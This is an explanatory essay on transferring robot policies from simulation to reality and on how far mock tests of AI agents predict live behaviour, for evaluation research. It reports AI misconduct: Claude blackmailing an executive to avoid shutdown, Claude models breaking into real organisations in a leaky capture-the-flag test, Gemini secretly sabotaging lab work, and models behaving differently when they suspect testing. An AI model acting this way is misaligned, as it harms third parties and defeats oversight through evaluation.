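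Even a good fit describes only one room under the conditions she recorded. Engineers therefore often randomise the simulator's parameters too, a technique called domain randomisation. The program might draw a new k between 0.05 and 0.15 for each training run and add random errors to the readings. A fixed pair of thresholds then has to work reasonably well across the whole range. A policy with a memory can do better, because it can estimate k from successive readings. With the heater off, a fall from 20 to 18.9 means k is 0.1, and a fall from 20 to 18.35 means k is 0.15. The policy can acquire a state that tracks how leaky the room is, even though no sensor measures this.

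Choosing the range takes some care, because at k = 0.2 the heater could never warm the room above 19 degrees and no policy could keep it comfortable. Randomisation also can't prepare a policy for every fault that nobody thought to include, such as a thermometer that sticks.

Finally, the engineer attaches the physical sensors and motors. She converts the thermometer's signal to the scale of the simulated readings and connects the policy's output to a heater. If the policy then works without further training, engineers call the transfer zero-shot.

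*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a policy trained entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a cube with one robotic hand, while a conventional algorithm decided which faces to turn. The training program widened the ranges of the simulation's random parameters as the policy improved. The physical hand solved the cube in 60 per cent of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, but in only 20 per cent for the hardest scrambles, which took 26.

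Some newer systems start from a general-purpose AI model. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter model that can process images and text. In each round, the model received camera images and the robot arm's position, reasoned in words, and output the next position for the gripper. Separate control software calculated the joint movements. During training, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

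Tang and colleagues then tested the model on a type of physical two-armed robot that they had not used in training. The robot had to pick up an object in 20 trials and push three blocks into line with a set square in another 10. It succeeded in 18 of the 30 trials. The original model succeeded in none, and a version trained only on simulated single-arm tasks succeeded in 7. In simulation, the final model had succeeded about 75 per cent of the time on the same two kinds of task. With only 30 physical trials, its true success rate on the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent.

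Tang and colleagues started from a model that already knew a great deal about the world, not one that knew only a simulator. In one demonstration, the robot had to test whether a solution was alkaline, and the model chose phenolphthalein over iodine and ethanol, using knowledge it had not learned from simulated blocks. In terms of the earlier limit, the model's starting state S₀ already contained a lot of information about physical things.

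Transfer was uneven in a more specialised system. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a robot that uses a policy trained in simulation to align a wrench with a nut. The robot succeeded in 23 of 31 physical trials with the object size used in training, 12 of 15 with a second size, and 5 of 15 with a third.

### Training inside a learned world model

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy inside a world model that had learned from recordings of robots. Given a camera image and a planned arm movement, the world model generates video of what would happen next. Another AI model, GPT-4o, then classifies the generated video as a success or a failure, which determines the reward.

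Sharma and colleagues started with a policy that had learned by imitating human-operated or scripted robots. They trained one copy in the world model and another in a conventional simulator, then tested both on a physical robot arm. The table gives their success rates.

| Task on the physical robot | Imitation only | Then a conventional simulator | Then the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
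| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The copy of the policy trained in the world model did better on three of the four tasks, but the two copies' training differed in more than the simulator. The starting policy rarely completed tasks in the conventional simulator, so the researchers gave partial credit there. But they also trained the copy in that simulator on simulated versions of the test scenes, while the copy in the world model did not train on those tasks.

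In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the policy extra training on videos generated from a single image of the test scene. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62 to 100 per cent, but it generally got worse at other tasks. They also warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics", movements that work only in the generated video. Karl Sims's simulated swimmers similarly exploited errors in his program.

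A high success rate inside a world model is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work outside it. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares two such models with a physical robot and finds that tasks tend to be easier in both models than on the robot. One remedy is to keep using the physical robot during training, so that the learner is never in a closed simulation. In *WorldSample* (2026), a policy trained on both physical and generated attempts had an average success rate of 82 per cent over five tasks, compared with 56 per cent for an established method of training on a physical robot.

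### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's performance can differ between a simulator and the physical system. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and R, and a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy's value, V, is its expected total discounted reward. V is at most R/(1−γ), the value of receiving R at every step.

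Let ε be the simulator's largest error in a single step, measured by total variation, which is the largest difference between the simulated and physical probabilities of any outcome. For example, if a simulated hand never drops a cube but the physical hand drops it once every hundred steps, ε is 0.01.

Write V̂ for the value in the simulator, and P and P̂ for the probabilities of the next state, s′, in the physical system and in the simulator. If the rewards are the same in both, then from any state s

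V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)]V̂(s′)

Let Δ be the largest difference between V and V̂ for any state. The first term on the right is then at most γΔ. The second is at most γεR/(1−γ), because the probabilities differ by at most ε and V̂ is never more than R/(1−γ). So Δ ≤ γΔ + γεR/(1−γ), which rearranges to

Δ ≤ γεR/(1−γ)²

With ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the error is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, rewards much further in the future matter, and the bound rises to 99 out of a possible 100, so an error of 1 per cent per step leaves almost no guarantee.

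Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the second figure is too pessimistic. The standard proof lets the error go on accumulating even after the predictions are already completely wrong. A hand that has dropped the cube for good can't drop it again. They derive the best possible general bound, which for identical rewards is

Δ ≤ R/(1−γ) − R/(1−γ(1−ε))

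This gives about 0.83 in the first case and 49.7 in the second. No smaller bound would always be correct. With the cube, if the simulated hand earns 1 at every step forever and the physical hand earns nothing after its first drop, their values at γ = 0.99 are 100 and about 50.3, a difference of about 49.7.

The lemma compares the same policy in two systems. Engineers also want to know how much they lose by choosing the best policy in the simulator instead of the best one in the physical world. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the bound. At γ = 0.99 this limit is about 99.5, so even the improved bound guarantees very little.

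The lemma also assumes that someone has already matched the simulator's states with the physical ones. It compares what each system does next from the same state s, and Lobel and Parr specify that the two systems share their states and actions. For the thermostat, someone must have decided that a room number of 18.9 and air at 18.9 degrees Celsius are the same state. Suppose the simulator is perfect, so ε is 0, but the engineer attaches a thermometer that reports Fahrenheit. At 10 degrees Celsius, the thermostat receives 50 and leaves the heater off. It wouldn't turn the heater on until the room fell below about −7 degrees Celsius. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the error is in the matching and not in the simulator's predictions.

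Giordani and Mari's definition of simulation shows what a correct match requires. Let f be the rule by which the physical system changes, f̂ the simulator's rule, and σ a mapping from physical states to simulated ones. For every physical state x,

σ(f(x)) = f̂(σ(x))

The mapping must give the same result whether we let the physical system run for one step and then translate its state, or translate first and then run the simulator. A Celsius thermometer gives a mapping that meets this condition for B's room, but a gauge that reads the water level in centimetres also gives one for the draining tank described earlier. If the engineer connected the same trained thermostat to that gauge and a pump, it would keep the water near 20 centimetres as well as it keeps a room near 20 degrees.

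Lobel and Parr mention bisimulation metrics, which can compare systems with entirely different states. But these metrics compare rewards and transitions, so they would match the room number to the air and the water equally well. The semantic question is again what the room number stands for, and the engineer answers it when she chooses which instrument to attach.

Designers also did this work for the robot that lined up blocks. Tang and colleagues described the physical robot's coordinate system and cameras in the model's instructions, and report that its success depends heavily on those instructions. In a learned world model, much of the matching comes from the recordings, because the generated images have the same form as those from the physical robot's camera.

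### Three accounts of a transferred state

Suppose the thermostat learns its thresholds in the calibrated simulation, and an engineer then connects it to a thermometer and heater in someone's house. There are at least three accounts of what happens to the meaning of "too cold".

One view is that the agent's state gains its meaning when the agent is connected to the physical world. Giordani and Mari's requirement of local interaction and Harnad's emphasis on transducers both suggest this view. An objection is that the thermostat works from the first minute, before it can learn anything about the house, so its state must already have had meaning. But a spare part can fit a car it has never touched, so working immediately does not require earlier meaning.

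Another possibility is that the state inherits its meaning from the designers' measurements. Lusk's argument about data comes closest to this, although he does not apply it to agents. The case for inherited meaning is stronger for the policy that Sharma and colleagues trained. The drawers in its generated videos look as they do because cameras recorded physical drawers, so a state that responds to a generated drawer handle depends indirectly on physical handles. The argument doesn't work for a simulator whose numbers somebody made up. Even for the calibrated thermostat, the inherited information is about the engineer's test room, while the "too cold" state now switches on a heater in a different house.

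The remaining account is that the state changes its referent, the thing it is about. A virtual realist could say that "too cold" was about a stored number during training and is about the air after the connection. If someone rescued one of Putnam's brains from its vat and it spent years among trees, its word "tree" would presumably come to refer to them. It is hard to say when the change would happen for either the brain or the thermostat. A simpler description is that "too cold" could still be about a stored number, because the computer stores each thermometer reading before it applies the thermostat's rule. That number now depends on the air.

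Connecting the thermostat to the water tank instead makes the accounts disagree:

| Account | "Too cold" in training | Connected to the house | Connected to the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains meaning on connection | Not about anything outside | About the air temperature | About the water level |
| Inherits meaning from measurements | About temperature | About temperature | Still about temperature, so mistaken |
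| Changes its referent | About a stored number | About the air temperature | About the water level |

The thermostat behaves the same whichever account is right, so a transfer experiment alone can't decide between them. We can make some progress by separating the thermostat's present state from its learned thresholds. The present state carries no information about today's temperature in the house during closed training, but it does after the connection. The thresholds carry information about the test room from training onwards. So the first account fits the present state and the second fits the thresholds, at least if carrying information is enough for meaning. A change of referent is useful only to someone who already thinks the simulated state was about a stored number, and even they can do without it if they use the simpler description.

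### What successful transfer supports

If a policy works on a physical robot without further training, that is good evidence that the simulator reproduced the relations between actions and readings that the policy relies on. It doesn't show that the policy's states were about physical things during training, since the thermostat would have worked just as well on the tank. Failure doesn't show that those states were meaningless either. The robot that aligned a wrench with one size of object in only 5 of 15 trials may not have been precise enough for that size.

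A robot's success also doesn't show what it is responding to. To find out, experimenters have to change its surroundings, as the observer did when she pointed a hair dryer at the thermostat. Tang and colleagues report tests of this kind in simulation. They compared their model, which had so far trained on only one set of simulated tasks, with π0.5, a robot-control model that had learned the same tasks from demonstrations. In the standard scenes, π0.5 succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time and their model 74.4 per cent.

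When the objects swapped places, π0.5 succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time and the other model 57.5 per cent. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction gave a different task, π0.5 succeeded 0.75 per cent of the time and the other model 57.4 per cent. According to Tang and colleagues, π0.5 tended to carry out the task it had learned in that scene, whatever the new instruction. Its movements seem to have depended more on recognising a familiar scene than on the instruction or the object's position. Testing it only in the scenes it had trained on, whether simulated or physical, would not have revealed this.

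## What do simulated tests show about software agents?

Moving a software agent out of a simulation may only require changing one address in a settings file, whereas moving a robot's policy out of a simulator requires fitting cameras and motors. Many software agents consist of a language model, which is a program that has learned to continue text, and tools, which are other programs the model can call. The model writes a command, a tool carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. Companies often test these agents with mock tools, which return the kind of text a real tool would but do nothing outside the test.

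### One command and two mailboxes

Suppose an office agent writes a command to send Maria the message "The meeting is now at three".

| | Mock mailbox | Live mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes | The "send" command | The same command |
| The tool returns | "Message sent" | "Message sent" |
| What changes outside the agent | A list in the test program | Maria's inbox, and perhaps when she turns up |

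In the earlier notation, the agent's next state is f(d, m(w)), where m(w) is the text "Message sent" in both cases. Only the effect on the world, g(w, a(d)), differs. If someone cut the wire to thermostat A's heater, the air would keep cooling and the strip would respond. The office agent, however, may never hear from Maria again, so it may never see anything that reveals which mailbox it has. It could ask her a question, but the testers can have a second language model write her answer.

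A mock command can control some things and not others. In an experiment published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 used screenshots and a virtual mouse to handle an invented firm's e-mail. It found messages showing that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it sent him a veiled threat. According to a caption, the scenario is "fictional but Claude is controlling a real computer". The model's clicks changed what was on that computer, but the threat could not affect Kyle because he did not exist.

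The thermostat label "too cold" in program B was connected with temperature only through the programmer. A language model, however, has learned from text by people who have sent e-mails and missed meetings, so its words may already be about such things even when its tools are mocks. Similarly, someone who drops a letter into a stage-prop postbox hasn't posted it, but she knew what posting was and what the letter said. Harnad would reject this comparison for a model that has only ever dealt in text, though he could still agree that a failed attempt at control is different from a meaningless message.

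### A test with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a test network to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Across six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

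At the start, Anthropic, Irregular and the models all believed the exercise was sealed, but the break-ins still affected the three organisations. An action is therefore not simulated just because everyone involved interprets it that way. Whether a command acts on the world depends on what it is connected to. The break-ins support Cariani's treatment of control as a relation between a device and its surroundings, at least for effects of this kind, but they don't settle what the models' words were about.

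The records show that three models interpreted their situation differently. In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company's systems were real, and it carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned its way into dismissing the concern. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date on the computers, 2026, as a sign that the scene was staged. A model learns about the present from text collected before its release, so the correct date can look invented. When strangers' computers reacted to what it had done, it assumed the reactions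 were scripted.

The third model, an internal research version, also treated the systems it reached as simulated for most of its run. Later it found that one of them belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic is describing its own failure, and its account relies on what the models wrote while reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted as they did. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The case is weaker for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed real systems were part of the challenge, but reports that reasoning for only two of the four runs.

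This kind of failure can happen even when no one has left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it again took unauthorised actions there. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed the case on 4 August.

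### How well can a model recognise a test?

In the incidents that Anthropic reported, models mistook real situations for tests. Most research deals with the opposite case, in which a model correctly recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of language models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each model a few fixed questions about where a record came from. One question in their pool, whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone "in a concrete, real-world way", is about control, and the model has to answer it from text alone.

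Li and colleagues scored the answers by the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of ordinary use. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

Some of that success may reflect differences between the models that wrote the replies, rather than an ability to recognise tests. In a separate check on ordinary conversations, which model wrote the replies accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. All six judge models rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the least test-like. Li and colleagues also measured only what models can do when asked, not whether they raise the question themselves or act on the answer.

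Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to separate the task from its surroundings in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They summarised tasks from logs of the institute's staff using Claude as a coding assistant, then reran them in a mock setting where another model played the user and wrote every tool's reply. When shown one real and one mock session, the best model identified the mock one 62 per cent of the time, and most models did worse than chance.

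The institute also wrote scenarios that gave a model the chance to sabotage safety research. The models rated these as more test-like than real sessions, even though the mock tools were the same. They seem to have found the invented tool replies convincing, but not the stories. In 26.5 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test, and this rose to 36.3 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. When it mentioned this, the model running the test could rewind the conversation and try something else. The tested model kept no record of the abandoned attempt, so it had even less evidence than an observer with a short memory.

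A language model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models. In every one, a simple linear measure of that activity separated test questions from ordinary requests with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet hints that a model suspected a test appeared in at most 6.1 per cent of any model's answers.

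The test questions came from standard question sets and the ordinary requests from people's chats, so they differed in layout as well as purpose, and the internal measure could have been responding to either. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that measures of this kind respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail on freely worded ones. The same problem arose with the metal strip, and here only an experiment that varies layout and purpose separately can solve it.

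### From a test result to a prediction

In its 2025 e-mail study, Anthropic also told Claude to decide, before acting, whether its situation was a test or real. Claude resorted to blackmail more often when it said the situation was real. According to thezvi's blog post *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, it did so in 55 per cent of those runs and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

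We can work out what such a difference would do to a forecast. Let q be the share of runs in which the model concludes that it is in a test, b_T its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and b_R its rate in the others. The overall rate is then

q b_T + (1 − q) b_R

Suppose the model concludes "test" in 90 per cent of tests and in 10 per cent of live cases. With the blackmail figures, testers would see a rate of about 11 per cent, and the live rate in the same situations would be about 50 per cent. In general, the live rate exceeds the test rate by

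(q_test − q_live)(b_R − b_T)

This is zero if either bracket is zero. A test can therefore be a fair guide even for a suspicious model, provided that the model is just as suspicious in live use or behaves the same whatever it suspects. Souly and colleagues argue that if the tasks in a test match those in live use, models should reason about being tested roughly equally often in both. Matching is difficult for high-stakes tasks, because few people yet give such tasks to models outside a test.

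According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the results would not be reliable.

The calculation assumes that the model's verdict causes the difference in behaviour. The blackmail figures can't establish this, because the runs were grouped by Claude's own verdict. Some runs may have contained details that made the story less believable and also made Kyle's plan seem less urgent. Those details would then explain both the verdict and the restraint.

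Researchers can get better evidence of a cause by directly altering a model's internal activity, which they call steering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying it was in a test. In some cases this made misaligned actions more likely. Steering is imprecise, however, and when Heidari and colleagues steered one of their models strongly enough, it returned empty answers.

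Suspicion of a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, either. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* finds that models which detect a test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. Mythos 5's reasoning in its capture-the-flag run looks like the second case. The kind of test a model suspects also matters, and a single number for b_T would hide that difference. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of ability than when it treated the request as a test of limits.

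In a third pattern, suspecting a test makes no clear difference to what the model does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the laboratory's work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues say this split is weak evidence either way because there were so few runs.

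### The coin or the end of the level

An agent that never considers whether it is being tested can still behave differently outside the test, because its training may have left open what it was supposed to pursue. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the standard example, a simple video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and is rewarded only for collecting a single coin at the far right.

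Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game and then moved the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they report that the agents generally ignored the coin and competently reached the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for a goal its trainers did not intend.

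In every training level, reaching the coin also meant reaching the end. Rewarding either one would have produced the same scores throughout training, so training could not favour one over the other. The creature on the ring failed because its food and poison smelled alike, whereas the CoinRun agent could see the coin and the wall separately, but its reward never depended on the difference.

Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't help. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 such levels collected the relocated coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small advantage could come from better dodging rather than from seeking coins, since the trained agent ran straight past coins that were not in its way.

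A little variety in training helps a great deal if it is the right kind. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level. An agent trained on those levels went on to collect coins anywhere. Training had to include enough cases in which the coin was not at the end of the level, but it did not have to include every position the agent would later meet.

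Theories of content may disagree about what the first agent's goal referred to once the coin had moved. A causal theory suggests that it referred to the end of the level, because the agent's movements depended on where the level ended. Millikan's theory might favour the coin, because collecting coins earned the reward that shaped the agent. On that reading, running past a coin is a mistake. Neither answer changes what the agent does next, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing what it responds to, whichever theory is right.

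The office agent's goal could be similarly ambiguous. Suppose it is trained in a mock office and rewarded whenever the mail tool returns "Message sent". The designers want it to keep colleagues informed, but the mock office has no colleagues, only confirmations and stored messages. After deployment, the agent writes to an address that Maria no longer uses, and the tool returns the usual confirmation. If the agent's goal is to get confirmations, it will stop there, but if its goal is to inform colleagues, it will follow up when Maria misses the meeting.

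The designers can also add mock cases that separate the goal of getting a "Message sent" result from the goal of informing Maria. The tool could return "Message sent", a later message could show that Maria knew nothing, and the agent could be rewarded for trying another way to reach her. This doesn't require a real Maria, but the designers have to think of the case, and nobody can list every pair of goals that a mock office fails to separate.

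### What carries over from a mock test

The live agent is the same program as the tested one, so if it receives the same kinds of text equally often, it will write the same kinds of command equally often, whatever its states are about. Suppose it sends a file to the wrong person in 30 of 1,000 mock tasks. If live requests and replies resemble the mock ones in every way that affects the agent, its owners should expect an error rate of about 3 per cent, with sampling error alone putting the true rate between roughly 2 and 4 per cent. This forecast doesn't depend on whether a name such as "Maria" referred to anyone during the test.

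The resemblance has to cover the replies the agent receives as well as the commands it sends. A real Maria might reply angrily or forward the message to a lawyer, and the agent's next step would then depend on text that the mock office never produced. Over a long task, small differences like these can add up, as they do for a robot, so the resemblance may hold for the first command but not for the fiftieth.

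The mock test counts wrong commands but doesn't measure their effects, so to forecast harm, the owners also have to study what the live tool is connected to. The same misdirected file might be harmless in one live office and end someone's career in another. In the capture-the-flag exercises, breaking into the target was the assigned task, but the same kind of act became an intrusion when the target belonged to a company outside the exercise.

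The mock test's 3 per cent figure is reliable for a real office only to the extent that people there write similar requests. Proving that the agent's "Maria" did or did not refer to a person during the test would not change that. Philosophers can reasonably dispute whether Claude threatened anybody in the e-mail experiment, given that Kyle did not exist. But whether it would send the same message to a real executive depends on how it responds to the text it receives, including any text that leads it to conclude that the situation is real.
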